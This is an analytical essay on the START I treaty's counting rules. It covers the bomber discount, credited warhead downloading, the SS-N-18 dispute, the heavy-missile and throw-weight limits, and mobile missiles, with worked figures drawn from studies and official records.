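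The practical argument was that bomber loads are hard to verify. Reentry vehicles stay on a missile, where inspectors can count them, but crews load a bomber only for a particular mission or period of alert. According to Pifer, this is why counting actual loads would not have worked for bombers in 2010.

Scouras's figures make it possible to test how large a discount these differences could justify. He estimated how many weapons would reach their targets after a Soviet first strike for each warhead counted under the treaty. The estimate multiplies the share of weapons available, the share on alert, the share of those surviving the attack and the share that work, then allows for the discount. On an ordinary day, without a crisis to put more bombers on alert, his assumptions give:

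- submarine missile: 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.50
- ALCM bomber with 20 missiles, counted as ten: 0.9 × 0.3 × 1.0 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.43
- penetrating bomber with 16 weapons, counted as one: 0.9 × 0.3 × 1.0 × 0.8 × 16 = 3.46

The two bomber figures assume every weapon gets past air defences, so the real figures would be lower. Even with its discount, an ALCM bomber delivered less per counted warhead than a submarine missile. A penetrating bomber delivered more per counted warhead than any missile if at least about a quarter of its weapons got through.

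By this measure, the two-for-one discount on ALCMs looks reasonable, and a discount of sixteen to one looks far too generous. The results depend heavily on the alert rate. If all available bombers were on alert, the ALCM bomber's figure would rise to 1.44, and the bomber would outperform submarine missiles as long as more than half its ALCMs got through. The calculation concerns retaliation, so it does not measure how much less threatening a bomber is as a first-strike weapon.

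### Objections and the threshold

Robert Norris and Thomas Cochran argued against the discount in mid-1990, during the talks. They worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that published estimates of nuclear arsenals. They said the negotiators had used counting rules to protect military programmes, so the real cuts would be much smaller than the advertised 50 percent. Norris and Cochran wanted the next treaty to count every bomb, short-range missile and ALCM, and wrote that verification difficulties "should not be used as an excuse" to exempt these weapons.

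One estimate put the number of air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) that would escape the count at about 1,000. This fits a force of 95 B-52Hs with 20 ALCMs each, which would carry 1,900 missiles but be counted as carrying 950, leaving 950 uncounted. However, the United States then had only about 1,600 operational ALCMs, so the same bombers would have left about 650 uncounted.

A bomber's load is hard to see, which is a good reason to use an agreed number. But only the strategic argument can justify setting that number at one, well below capacity. The negotiators could have chosen 12 or 16 without needing any more inspections. The treaty also counted ALCM bombers beyond the threshold at the maximum load they were equipped to carry, so both governments evidently thought they could verify that maximum.

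That argument also has a weakness. Bombers are most useful when many are on alert, so a country that relies on them has a strong reason to ready its forces in a crisis. Scouras found that the forces making the most use of the bomber discount tended to gain the most from going on alert. He considered this a drawback because such preparations could help a crisis get out of control.

Soviet negotiators objected to the undercount from the start. In January 1990 they wanted each ALCM bomber to count as the largest load it was equipped to carry, while the United States wanted each to count as ten warheads. For the American bomber forces that Scouras examined, the Soviet rule would have raised the number of bomber warheads counted to between 1,997 and 2,266. The United States would then have had to give up between 897 and 1,166 missile warheads to stay under the 6,000 limit.

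The treaty used the American rule, a flat count of ten warheads per bomber, for the first 150 American bombers equipped with air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs). Beyond 150, it used the Soviet rule and counted the ALCMs each bomber was actually equipped to carry. The official commentary describes the use of the Soviet rule as a compromise to ease Soviet concerns about undercounting. This compromise had little effect on the United States, because the forces that Scouras considered plausible had only 90 to 97 ALCM bombers. The cap of 20 ALCMs per bomber was probably the more valuable concession, since without it the United States could have added more missiles to the same aircraft without raising its warhead count.

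### Designing a force around the rule

Scouras asked what forces the United States should build if it took the counting rules as given. He used the word "loopholes" for both the rule that counted each penetrating bomber as one warhead and the American proposal to count each ALCM bomber as ten, regardless of load. In a footnote he explained that he knew no better word for rules that could, in theory, let the number of weapons rise under a treaty meant to reduce it.

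The counting rule gave the United States an incentive to favor bombers over missiles. Retiring one Peacekeeper missile would free ten attributed warheads, enough for ten B-2s carrying a total of 160 weapons, provided that the United States had room under the limit on delivery vehicles.

The table shows four of his bomber forces. He assumed 16 weapons on each penetrating bomber, 20 ALCMs on a B-52H, 22 on a B-1 and 30 on a new ALCM bomber. The last column applies the final treaty's cap of 20.

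| Bomber force | Treaty count | Weapons in the study | Weapons with the final cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 penetrating B-1s, 95 B-52Hs with ALCMs | 1,047 | 3,452 | 3,452 |
| 132 penetrating B-2s, 97 B-1s with ALCMs | 1,102 | 4,246 | 4,052 |
| 100 B-2s and 97 B-1s, all penetrating, 95 B-52Hs with ALCMs | 1,147 | 5,052 | 5,052 |
| 200 penetrating bombers, 90 new ALCM bombers | 1,100 | 5,900 | 5,000 |

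Between the first force and the last, the treaty count rises by 5 percent, while the number of weapons rises by 71 percent, or 45 percent with the cap. An outsider could have learned very little from the count about which force the United States had built.

The first force needed no new aircraft. Scouras designed the last force without considering what the United States already owned, and limited it to 200 penetrating bombers only because he assumed more would cost too much. He thought the logic of the American position could eventually lead to an arsenal larger than the one in 1989.

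Fitting a bomber with even one long-range nuclear ALCM raised its count from one to ten, so the rules favoured putting ALCMs on as few bombers as possible and filling those bombers up. They also discouraged using a bomber to launch ALCMs and then fly on to drop bombs. Scouras therefore recommended continuing the B-2 programme and keeping the B-1 as a penetrating bomber, since converting it to carry ALCMs would have used up far more of the warhead limit.

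He also suggested that the United States consider a limit of 300 to 400 penetrating bombers, in case the Soviet Union exploited the rule in a way Washington did not intend to. The final treaty contained no such limit.

### What the United States built

The United States did not build the large bomber force that the rules allowed. The Air Force had planned to buy 132 B-2s but ended up with far fewer. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico, cites a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate of up to 20 B-2s with up to 16 weapons each. Counting each bomber as one warhead would leave up to 20 × 15 = 300 weapons out of the total. With the 200 penetrating bombers in Scouras's largest force, the same rule would have left out 3,000.

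The treaty did not force this outcome. *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, points out that START I required no specific cuts in bombers. Money was a more likely constraint. The favourable counting rule meant that each bomber used up little of the treaty's limits, but it did not lower the bomber's price, and Norris and Cochran had already warned in 1990 that budget pressure might end the B-2 programme or shrink it drastically.

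The division of work between the aircraft did match Scouras's advice. The B-52H carried the ALCMs, while the B-1 and B-2 counted as penetrating bombers. That is weak evidence that the rule shaped the force, because the Air Force had deployed the B-1 without ALCMs before the two sides agreed on the final rule, though the rule gave the Air Force a reason to leave the B-1 as it was.

The new ALCM bomber with 30 missiles did not appear either. The B-52H was still carrying the ALCMs in January 2026, when *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) put the maximum load of the 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs at 920 ALCMs, or 20 each. START I would have counted those bombers as 460 warheads, and New START counted them as 46, because it counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead.

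## How missiles could be credited with fewer warheads

Article III, paragraph 5, of START I let a government lower the number of warheads attributed to a missile, but only within narrow limits. Writers use "downloading" both for this procedure and for loading a missile with fewer warheads. Credited downloading reduces both the real load and the attributed number, while uncredited downloading reduces only the real load.

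Suppose the United States took two warheads off each of 100 Minuteman IIIs, leaving 100 warheads on them instead of 300. The missiles would still count as 300 warheads unless the United States received credit for the removal. Credit would lower the count to 100, freeing 200 attributed warheads for other missiles.

The difference also matters if the warheads are put back on the missiles. The uncredited missiles already count at three warheads each, so reloading them would not break any limit. But if the United States reloaded the credited missiles after using the freed 200 elsewhere, it would have 200 more warheads than the treaty counted. That is probably why the negotiators did not restrict uncredited downloading but argued about credited downloading until the last weeks of the talks.

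### The fear of refilled missiles

Both governments wanted some credit for downloading, which meant removing warheads from existing missiles. They had to cut their missile warheads by 40 to 50 percent to reach the limit of 4,900, and downloading let them do so while keeping the missiles. The Pentagon proposed to cut the Minuteman III from three warheads to one or two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Advisers Clear Up U.S. Position on START Pact* (1991). The newspaper also reported that experts on both sides liked the idea because spreading warheads over more missiles gives an attacker more targets to hit and less confidence of success.

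The objection to downloading was that either side could put the removed warheads back. In *Letter From President Bush to Soviet President Gorbachev*, delivered in June 1991, President Bush wrote that they "could readily be replaced", so one side's total might change quickly and unpredictably. He wanted to limit downloading sharply. In *Letter From Soviet President Gorbachev to President Bush*, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the two of them had agreed a year earlier to aim for fewer warheads per missile in later talks. He argued that if the treaty banned downloading, each side would eventually have to build new missiles that carried fewer warheads, which would waste money and prolong the arms race.

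American officials were divided. National Security Adviser Brent Scowcroft worried more than Secretary of State James Baker about empty warhead places on Soviet missiles, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that this split had kept American negotiators from seriously pursuing a settlement. Scowcroft (1991) wrote *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* to prepare Bush for the meeting that settled the American position. The plan was to make concessions on missile test data and on the definition of a new missile type, while "holding firm on missile downloading".

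The newspaper reported that downloading might create as many as 2,000 empty places on each side's missiles, and that a country that refilled them could have up to 40 percent more warheads than its rival. The percentage fits the treaty's ceiling on missile warheads. A side could take credit for 2,000 warheads, use the freed room for other missiles until it reached 4,900 again, and then reload:

- 2,000 places: 4,900 + 2,000 = 6,900 warheads, 41 percent above the ceiling
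- 1,250 places, the limit in the final treaty: 4,900 + 1,250 = 6,150 warheads, 26 percent above it

These are upper bounds. They assume that the country has enough stored warheads and that all its other missiles already carry full loads.

They also leave out the room for extra warheads on missiles that had not been downloaded. On the American Trident IIs alone, that room was larger than the whole allowance of 1,250. Bush acknowledged this kind of uncertainty in his letter, writing that the warhead numbers of 1987 had already "accepted an element of unpredictability" and that downloading would add to it.

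### The limits in paragraph 5

The final rules let each side lower its warhead count by at most 1,250 at any one time by crediting missiles with fewer warheads. The American reductions could come from the Minuteman III and up to two other existing missile types. The Soviet reductions included four warheads for every deployed SS-N-18, a submarine missile, and could also come from up to two other existing types.

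The Federation of American Scientists commentary goes through the further restrictions on those other types:

- Each side could take credit for no more than 500 warheads on them at any one time.
- No missile's attributed number could fall by more than four from its level when the treaty was signed.
- Once a side had downloaded two of these types, it could not choose a third.

The limit of 500 applied at any one time, so a side that scrapped some of its downloaded missiles could download others of the same two types in their place.

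Removing two warheads from each of 336 Trident IIs would have required 672 credits, more than the limit of 500, so the United States could have received credit for removing at most one warhead per missile across the whole force. To get credit for removing more from some missiles, it would have had to leave others at eight.

The treaty restricted such partial downloading too. Land-based missiles of the same type at the same base had to have the same attributed number, as did submarine missiles of the same type whose submarines were based on the same ocean. All the Soviet SS-N-23s were on one ocean, so the Soviet Union could download either all of them or none. The United States had proposed this division by base and ocean, and the Soviet side accepted it at a ministers' meeting in Houston in December 1990. The rule presumably made inspections simpler, because inspectors at a missile base needed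 only one number for each type, and the host could not claim that a missile with too many warheads was one that had not been downloaded.

The Minuteman III was exempt from the limit of 500 but not from the rule about bases. The United States had to finish downloading it within seven years of the treaty's entry into force.

#### Effects on new missiles

Neither side could download a missile type introduced after the signing. Otherwise, a government could have used paragraph 5 to go below the minimum that the 40 percent rule set.

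Downloading an old missile could also restrict new ones. If a side lowered one of its land-based types to six warheads, it could not deploy any new land-based type with more than six. The same rule applied separately to submarine missiles. Credited downloading was therefore a poor way to make room for a new missile with many warheads.

The Minuteman III and SS-N-18 were exceptions and did not set this ceiling. If the SS-N-18's number had set the ceiling for new submarine missiles, Russia's new RSM-56 could have been credited with no more than three warheads. In January 2009, Russia listed 36 launchers for the RSM-56 with 216 attributed warheads, or six each.

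### Destroying the platform

The main physical safeguard concerned the "reentry vehicle platform", the mounting that holds the warheads at the front of the missile. If a side lowered the number of warheads a missile was credited with by more than two, it had to destroy the platform and install a new one. For the Minuteman III, it had to do this after removing even one warhead.

In June 1991, Gorbachev had suggested new platforms that could not hold the old number of warheads, as an answer to Bush's fear of reloading. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1991), which contains an American commentary on his letter, describes this as an old Soviet idea that the United States had rejected because it did not plan to change its platforms. Requiring new platforms on missiles that lost more than two warheads would not have affected American plans, since the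 United States meant to remove at most two from any missile. But Gorbachev also wanted new platforms on every downloaded Minuteman III, and the final treaty required them.

The safeguard was weak in several ways. A side could have used its entire allowance of 500 by taking two warheads off each of 250 missiles, without replacing any platforms. Where the rule did apply, the treaty did not define "platform", and the negotiators did not try to settle exactly what had to be destroyed, so each government could decide for itself based on the missile's design. Inspectors had no right to watch the destruction or see proof of it.

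The wording also falls short of what Gorbachev had offered. In the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, paragraph 5 requires the owner to destroy the old platform and replace it with "a new reentry vehicle platform", but doesn't specify how many reentry vehicles the new one may hold. According to the Congressional Research Service, the purpose was to leave no space for the larger number. The negotiators surely intended this, but a government would have had to infer it from the clause.

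The yearly inspections could reveal large-scale reloading only after it had happened. Inspectors could not find old platforms stored in a warehouse, and the warheads could legally stay in storage. The other side's warning therefore depended on whether the owner had destroyed its old platforms and how long it would need to make new ones.

Edward Rowny, who had led the American delegation earlier in the talks, objected to relying on Soviet assurances. He recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that "the Soviets were asking us to trust them" on the number of warheads a missile could carry. He accused them of trying the same thing with the SS-24, a missile launched from trains, by cutting it from ten warheads to five and keeping the spare weapons. A cut of that size would have fitted the Soviet proposal at Houston, which allowed the removal of five warheads from each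 missile, but it exceeded the final limit of four.

In a reasonable reply to this criticism, Gorbachev wrote that restoring the warheads would take more time and work than fitting long-range nuclear cruise missiles to all 95 American B-1 bombers. By his count those aircraft could have carried 1,900 such missiles, none of which the Soviet Union had insisted on counting. Neither he nor Bush estimated how long reloading a missile would take, so the comparison is hard to judge. The United States could at least argue that the Soviet Union would notice a large programme to convert B-1s, whereas outsiders might not notice a factory making missile platforms.

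### The SS-N-18

These arguments mattered for the SS-N-18 even before the treaty was finished. In the joint statement of December 1987, the two governments attributed seven warheads to the missile. When they exchanged data for the treaty, the Soviet Union listed it with three, and Baker raised the discrepancy at Houston.

*Letter From Soviet Foreign Minister Shevardnadze to Secretary of State Baker*, dated 30 December 1990, explains how the number had changed. The Soviet Union had tested the missile with both seven and three warheads, and had deployed about three quarters of the force with three. It still reported seven in 1987 because both sides then counted each missile at the highest number tested. It later replaced the seven-warhead missiles, using up the last seven-warhead front end in a test launch in August 1990, and none remained by 1 September.

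Shevardnadze also gave assurances that the Soviet Union had destroyed all its old front ends and had no plans to make more. He said the new ones had no room for more than three reentry vehicles, as American inspectors would be able to see. He pointed out that destroying the old front ends went further than the American proposals, which did not require anyone to destroy retired ones.

Inspectors could confirm part of this account by opening missiles to check that each held three reentry vehicles and perhaps that a fourth would not fit. They could not rule out that old front ends survived elsewhere. The missile itself was also no less powerful, since its throw-weight for treaty purposes, as Shevardnadze noted, had stayed the same.

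#### How much to charge for it

The United States accepted the count of three but wanted to treat the change as downloading. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to record the missile as it now was, without counting the change against the Soviet downloading allowance. To support this, Gorbachev wrote in his letter that only 64 missiles had gone from seven warheads to three before the data exchange, a reduction of 64 × 4 = 256 warheads. The others, he wrote, had already had three.

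The Memorandum listed 224 SS-N-18s in September 1990. Gorbachev's 64 would be 29 percent of that force, which agrees well enough with Shevardnadze's "about three quarters" for the rest. The final rule charged four warheads for every deployed missile, whatever its history:

- charge against the Soviet allowance: 224 × 4 = 896
- warheads removed, by Gorbachev's account: 64 × 4 = 256
- difference: 640

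The 640 warheads were an overcount in the 1987 number, which had attributed seven warheads to missiles that carried three. On this view, the Soviet Union was charged for correcting a mistake that had counted against it. But the charge equals the fall in the attributed total, and it makes sense if the concern is future reloading. If the Soviet Union had kept or rebuilt the old front ends, it could in principle have fitted them to all 224 missiles. How fair the charge was depends on how far one believes the assurance that the old front ends were gone.

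The two sides' proposals show how closely the SS-N-18 and the Minuteman III became linked:

| Proposal | Types each side could download | Limit on credited warheads | SS-N-18 | Minuteman III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, Houston, December 1990 | 2 | 1,250 | outside the limit | inside |
| American, Bush's letter, June 1991 | 1 | roughly equal cuts on the two missiles | the one Soviet type | the one American type |
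| Soviet, Gorbachev's letter, June 1991 | 2 | 750 | outside the limit | outside the limit |
| Treaty, July 1991 | up to 3 | 1,250 | inside | inside |

Bush's exchange would have been fairly even. The United States could have taken up to 1,000 warheads off 500 Minuteman IIIs, and the Soviet Union would have been credited with 896 fewer warheads. He would allow more downloading only if both sides agreed to it once the treaty was in force.

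Gorbachev offered to lower the limit from 1,250 warheads to 750, which looked like a large concession. American officials were unimpressed because he also wanted to move the Minuteman III outside the limit as well. According to the State Department commentary, this expanded American rights instead of reducing Soviet ones.

Baker and the new Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, settled the matter in July after four days of talks in Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Only One Issue Bars Arms Pact, Baker Reports*, the United States had wanted a maximum of 1,000 and the Soviet Union had first asked for more than 2,150. The Soviet figure is close to the 1,250 proposed at Houston plus 896 for the SS-N-18, which comes to 2,146. The final limit was the 1,250 that the Soviet side had named at Houston, but it now had to cover the SS-N-18 too. The number of types favored the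 Soviet Union, because the United States had preferred fewer than three.

With 224 SS-N-18s in service, the Soviet Union had only 1,250 − 896 = 354 warheads left for its other missiles. It would have had to retire at least 37 SS-N-18s to use the full 500.

### What the two countries used

Russia seems to have lowered the attributed number of warheads only for the SS-N-18. The State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009), with data for 1 January 2009, still lists Russia's other Soviet-era missiles with their original numbers, including ten warheads for the SS-18 and six for the SS-19. By then Russia had 96 SS-N-18 launchers, so the total reduction for that missile had fallen to 384 warheads. Russia could have downloaded other missiles by the full 500 warheads.

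The United States used about half its allowance. The table compares the 2009 data with the warhead total the same launchers would have had at their original numbers.

| Missile | Launchers | Original number | Count at original number | Count in January 2009 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 | 1,250 | 400 |
| Trident I | 96 | 8 | 768 | 576 | 192 |
| Trident II | 336 | 8 | 2,688 | 2,688 | 0 |
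| **Total** | **982** | | **5,106** | **4,514** | **592** |

The data do not show how the United States divided the Minuteman III credit of 400 warheads. The total of 1,250 fits either 350 launchers at three warheads and 200 at one, or 150 at three and 400 at two. The first is more plausible because it would have cost less. Every downloaded Minuteman III needed a new platform, and removing two warheads from each missile required half as many platforms as removing one.

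In July 2001 the Memorandum still attributed three warheads to every Minuteman III. The deadline for downloading that missile was 5 December, so the United States must have lowered the number in the last five months of the seven-year reduction period.

For the Trident I, 576 ÷ 96 gives six warheads per launcher, two fewer than the original eight. Two was the largest reduction allowed without a new platform, and it matches the plan in the 1991 telegram to remove at most two from any missile. The count therefore fell by 192 warheads without new platforms, the main physical safeguard against putting the warheads back. The reduction also meant that any new American submarine missile could have had no more than six warheads.

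Credited downloading let the United States meet START I's limits without eliminating more missile silos. If the same launchers had been counted at their original warhead numbers, the United States would have had 5,106 attributed missile warheads in 2009, 206 over the limit of 4,900. Adding the 1,062 attributed to its bombers gives 6,168, also above the overall limit of 6,000. To comply without the credit, it would have had to eliminate about 69 more Minuteman III silos. START II would have made such reductions much easier, for example by letting Russia download 105 SS-19s, according to the Federation of American Scientists analysis of that treaty.

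The Congressional Research Service says the United States had used the downloading provision on the Minuteman III and the Trident II. The 2009 data contradict this for the Trident II. All 336 Trident II launchers still counted as carrying eight warheads each, and the second credited type was the Trident I. After the Trident I reduction, the limits also left only 500 − 192 = 308 credits for other types, too few to take even one warhead off each of the 336 Trident IIs.

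The mistake may come from confusing the two kinds of downloading. The Navy could put fewer than eight warheads on a Trident II whenever it liked, but the missile still counted as eight under the treaty. By 2009, these lighter loads were one reason the treaty totals were far above the real ones.

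## The separate limits on heavy missiles and throw-weight

Under the 6,000 ceiling, ten warheads on one Soviet SS-18 counted the same as ten warheads on ten SS-25s. American negotiators considered the SS-18 far more dangerous, so they wanted separate limits on the largest missiles and on the total weight each side's missiles could carry. With only the general ceilings, the Soviet Union could have kept all 308 SS-18s, assigned 3,080 of the 4,900 missile warheads it was allowed to them, and made its cuts among older and smaller missiles.

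### The danger of large missiles

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had long wanted to limit or eliminate the heaviest Soviet missiles because the Soviet Union could have fitted them with more warheads or more powerful ones. The United States had no missile of that size and no plans to build one.

The State Department's data for January 2009 give the total throw-weight of each missile type. Dividing by the number of launchers shows how much each missile could carry:

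| Missile | Throw-weight, kg | Original attributed warheads | Kg per attributed warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 8,800 | 10 | 880 |
| SS-19 | 4,350 | 6 | 725 |
| SS-25 | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Trident II | 2,800 | 8 | 350 |
| Minuteman III | 1,150 | 3 | 383 |

The SS-18 had two and a half times as much throw-weight per attributed warhead as the Trident II. Not all of that weight was available for warheads, but the Soviet Union had already tested the SS-18 with more than the ten warheads attributed to it.

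The other worry was a surprise attack on missile silos. Norris and Cochran note that war planners normally assign two warheads to certain kinds of target to be sure of destroying them. If two warheads always destroy a silo, one SS-18 can destroy five:

- If each silo holds a ten-warhead missile, the attacker spends 10 warheads and destroys 50.
- If each silo holds a single-warhead missile, the attacker spends 10 warheads and destroys 5.

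An SS-18 was a good weapon for such an attack, but it was also a good target because two American warheads could destroy the ten it carried. In a crisis, a government with many warheads in a few known silos has a reason to fire before it loses them, and its opponent has a reason to strike first. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and its verification*, the cut in SS-18s was one of several measures meant to reduce the forces most capable of a first strike.

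### The limits on heavy missiles

The US State Department's text of START I defines a heavy ICBM as one with a launch weight above 106,000 kg or a throw-weight above 4,350 kg. Both numbers came from the Soviet data for the SS-19, according to the US government's commentary, which the Federation of American Scientists published. The SS-19 therefore matched both limits exactly and did not count as heavy. Other existing missiles could gain up to 21 percent in throw-weight, but on a plain reading of the definition, any gain would have made the SS-19 heavy.

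The treaty cut the heavy force from 308 missiles with 3,080 attributed warheads to 154 with 1,540. Because each SS-18 had to keep counting as ten warheads, the limits on missiles and on their warheads were equivalent. A lower count would have made each SS-18 take up less of the treaty's overall warhead limit without making the missile any smaller. For example, counting 125 of them at six warheads each would have freed 500 warheads for other missiles, the most that the downloading rules allowed.

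Article V also banned new types of heavy missile and any increase in the SS-18's launch weight or throw-weight. Neither side could put heavy missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, or convert other silos to hold them.

The Soviet Union could build a new SS-18 silo only as a replacement, after an accident or in "other extraordinary circumstances". In December 1990, a year before the country broke up, Foreign Minister Shevardnadze and Defence Minister Yazov explained that these circumstances might arise from "internal political processes taking place in our country". Shevardnadze later specified that the Soviet Union might need to relocate silos threatened by a political emergency, and that the exception did not allow extensive new construction.

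Article II set interim ceilings for total warheads but none for heavy missiles, so the Soviet Union could have left every SS-18 in place until the end of the seven-year reduction period. An exchange of letters on 30 July 1991 prevented this by requiring the Soviet Union to eliminate at least 22 heavy launchers a year, which over seven years adds up to the 154 it had to remove. The wording left some doubt about whether the promise was legally binding, so Foreign Minister Bessmertnykh signed another letter the next day to confirm that it was.

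The letters also required the Soviet Union to eliminate these launchers rather than convert them for smaller missiles, probably because a converted silo might later have held an SS-18 again. Once the force was down to 154, the Soviet Union could use either method for further cuts.

### Throw-weight as a second unit

The treaty's throw-weight total has the same form as its warhead total, with the throw-weight of one missile, T, in place of its attributed warheads:

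**total throw-weight = sum over all missile types of (N × T)**

The throw-weight limit of 3,600 metric tons was about 54 percent of the Soviet total of 6,626 tons in September 1990. The United States was already 1,239 tons below the limit and could have reached it only by deploying new, larger missiles.

By the spring of 1990, the two governments had agreed in principle to halve Soviet throw-weight but disagreed about the starting point. By Norris and Cochran's account, the United States wanted to measure from the end of 1986 and the Soviet Union from the date of signature. The treaty avoided the question by setting the limit as a fixed number of tons. That limit was slightly higher than half of the September 1990 level, which would have been 3,313 tons.

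A throw-weight limit is harder to evade than a warhead limit because throw-weight does not depend on how many warheads the parties attribute to a missile. When the Soviet Union's 224 SS-N-18s went from seven attributed warheads each to three, the attributed total fell by 896, but their combined throw-weight stayed at about 370 tons, or 1,650 kg per missile. The American Trident I's throw-weight also stayed the same when its count fell from eight warheads to six. A government could lower its warhead count by putting fewer warheads on its missiles or persuading the other side to accept a lower number, but it could lower its throw-weight total only by removing launchers or replacing missiles with smaller types.

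For a government that simply scrapped missiles, the ceiling added little. The Soviet Union had to reduce its missile warheads from 9,416 to 4,900. If it had done so by retiring a representative share of every type, its throw-weight would have fallen to:

6,626 × 4,900 ÷ 9,416 = 3,448 tons

That is already 152 tons below the throw-weight limit. The limit mattered more as a safeguard in case the Soviet Union tried to meet the warhead limit by reassigning warhead numbers or keeping mainly its largest missiles.

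Throw-weight would have been a poor substitute for counting warheads. Russia's RSM-56 submarine missile had a throw-weight of 1,150 kg and six attributed warheads, while the SS-25 had 1,200 kg and one. A limit on weight alone would have counted the SS-25 slightly more heavily than the RSM-56 and discouraged single-warhead missiles, which make a first strike less attractive. It would also have left out bombers.

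### Measuring a missile's throw-weight

Neither government could weigh the other's missiles, so both took throw-weight figures from flight tests. For a type already in service, the accountable throw-weight was the greatest recorded in any flight test of that type, so later tests with lighter loads could not lower it.

On most missiles, throw-weight meant the weight of everything that separated from the final stage, except the fuel that stage burned and the shroud, which protects the front of the missile during ascent. The Soviet side insisted on leaving out the shroud because it was not a useful military load. The US *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* notes that a government might still use a heavy shroud to test whether a missile could lift more.

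A government might also have loaded a test missile with ballast and dropped the ballast just before the engine stopped. If only the load remaining at the end had counted, the government could have learned how the missile flew with a heavier payload without raising the missile's throw-weight. The rules therefore counted everything that separated from the moment the final stage came within 1,000 metres per second of its speed at engine shutdown, or from the first release of a reentry vehicle or decoy if that came earlier.

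Some missiles have no separate releasing stage, so their final stage manoeuvres and releases the reentry vehicles. For these, the protocol included the weight of that stage and its remaining fuel in the throw-weight. The United States had negotiated this rule with the Soviet SS-N-23 in mind, but late in the talks Soviet negotiators declared that they had no missiles of this kind. The United States accepted the calculation that gave the SS-N-23 a lower throw-weight, but reserved the right to contest it for any new missile with a similar design.

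The first seven test flights of a new missile type normally did not count toward its throw-weight, because early Soviet tests carried extra measuring equipment over shorter distances. They did count if one of them showed a throw-weight that exceeded the highest in later tests by more than 20 percent or 250 kg, whichever was less. If the two sides disagreed about a figure, the owner's figure applied until they settled the dispute in the treaty's joint commission.

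Each side checked the other's figures with its own sensors and the test data the treaty required both to share. A heavier payload accelerates more slowly under the same thrust, so acceleration measurements help reveal its weight. In *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported high confidence in monitoring many, though not all, of the missile characteristics the treaty limited. It described the American ability to detect attempts to misrepresent those characteristics as excellent.

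The committee also found that US intelligence could count deployed silo-based missiles with "virtual certainty" but could not reliably tell on its own how many reentry vehicles a deployed missile carried. This is a strong argument for separate limits on heavy missiles and throw-weight, since both relied mainly on things the United States could observe well.

### Whether half the missiles meant half the threat

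The treaty halved the number of SS-18s but did not stop the Soviet Union from improving those that remained. The Soviet Union had rejected a US proposal to ban the modernisation of heavy missiles. Under the final text, it could replace older SS-18s with better ones as long as the replacements were not a new type and did not exceed the old weight limits. The treaty did not limit missile accuracy or the explosive power of warheads.

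Norris and Cochran's table of Soviet forces for mid-1990 lists 296 SS-18s with ten 550-kiloton warheads each and 12 of a newer version with ten 750-kiloton warheads. If the Soviet Union had gone on to equip all 154 permitted missiles with the larger warheads, their combined explosive power would have been:

- mid-1990: 2,960 × 0.55 + 120 × 0.75 = 1,718 megatons
- under the treaty: 1,540 × 0.75 = 1,155 megatons

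The number of warheads falls by half, but their explosive power falls by only a third. (The table's own total for 1990, 1,637 megatons, seems to include only one warhead for each of the 12 newer missiles.)

Accuracy matters even more against a silo. A common approximation for how well a warhead can destroy a hardened target is:

**lethality = Y^(2/3) ÷ CEP²**

Y is the explosive power and CEP is the radius within which half the warheads land. Going from 550 to 750 kilotons raises lethality by 23 percent. Also reducing the CEP by 22 percent would double the original lethality, so 1,540 improved warheads would have had the same combined lethality as 3,080 old ones. The 22 percent is the improvement that would have been enough to offset halving the number of warheads, not an estimate of the newer missiles' actual accuracy. Still, Norris and Cochran called growing accuracy the most important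 trend in strategic weapons over the previous two decades.

The reply to this argument is that greater accuracy does not fully make up for having fewer warheads, because each warhead can destroy only one silo. At two warheads per silo, 3,080 warheads could attack all 1,000 American silos with 1,080 left over, while 1,540 could attack only 770. Better accuracy might persuade planners to use one warhead per silo, but it would not compensate for missiles that failed to launch or broke down in flight.

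Norris and Cochran made a different objection. The SS-18 force had about three warheads for every American silo, and they thought that this ratio would "not improve very much" because the United States would have fewer silos too. Whether they were right depends on how many silos the United States kept:

| | SS-18 warheads | American silos | Warheads per silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | 3,080 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
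| Treaty limit, all American silos kept | 1,540 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| Treaty limit, 350 Minuteman II silos retired | 1,540 | 650 | 2.4 |
| January 2009 | 1,040 | 550 | 1.9 |

If the United States had retired 350 silos, as in one of the plans that Norris and Cochran considered, the Soviet Union could still have aimed two warheads from its remaining SS-18s at every silo left. By this measure the treaty achieved much less than its 50 percent cut suggests, even without counting the other Soviet missiles that could attack silos.

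The ratio is a poor guide to the overall danger, though. Retiring a silo makes the ratio worse but also leaves fewer American warheads exposed to attack. The cut in SS-18s reduced the threat to American silos by somewhat less than half, but in September 1990 those silos held only 2,450 of the 10,563 warheads attributed to the United States. Most of the rest were on submarines, which SS-18s could not target at sea.

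### Mobile missiles

START I also limited mobile land-based missiles to 1,100 attributed warheads, because these missiles were harder to track than those in silos. Satellites could find an SS-18's silo and keep watching it, but the Soviet Union moved its SS-25s on road vehicles and some of its SS-24s on trains. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States first proposed banning mobile missiles because it doubted it could find them in a war or count them in peacetime. It accepted a limit after the two sides had begun to work out how to monitor them.

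Article VI confined road-mobile launchers to declared areas of at most five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each, except during permitted movements. Monitors could also keep a permanent watch outside plants that assembled mobile missiles. The United States had wanted the same right at plants that made the rocket motors, but dropped the demand in return for Soviet concessions on the B-1 and B-2 bombers. The Senate committee called the American ability to monitor spare mobile missiles "questionable", although the Director of Central Intelligence judged that the Soviet Union had not hidden several hundred or more missiles.

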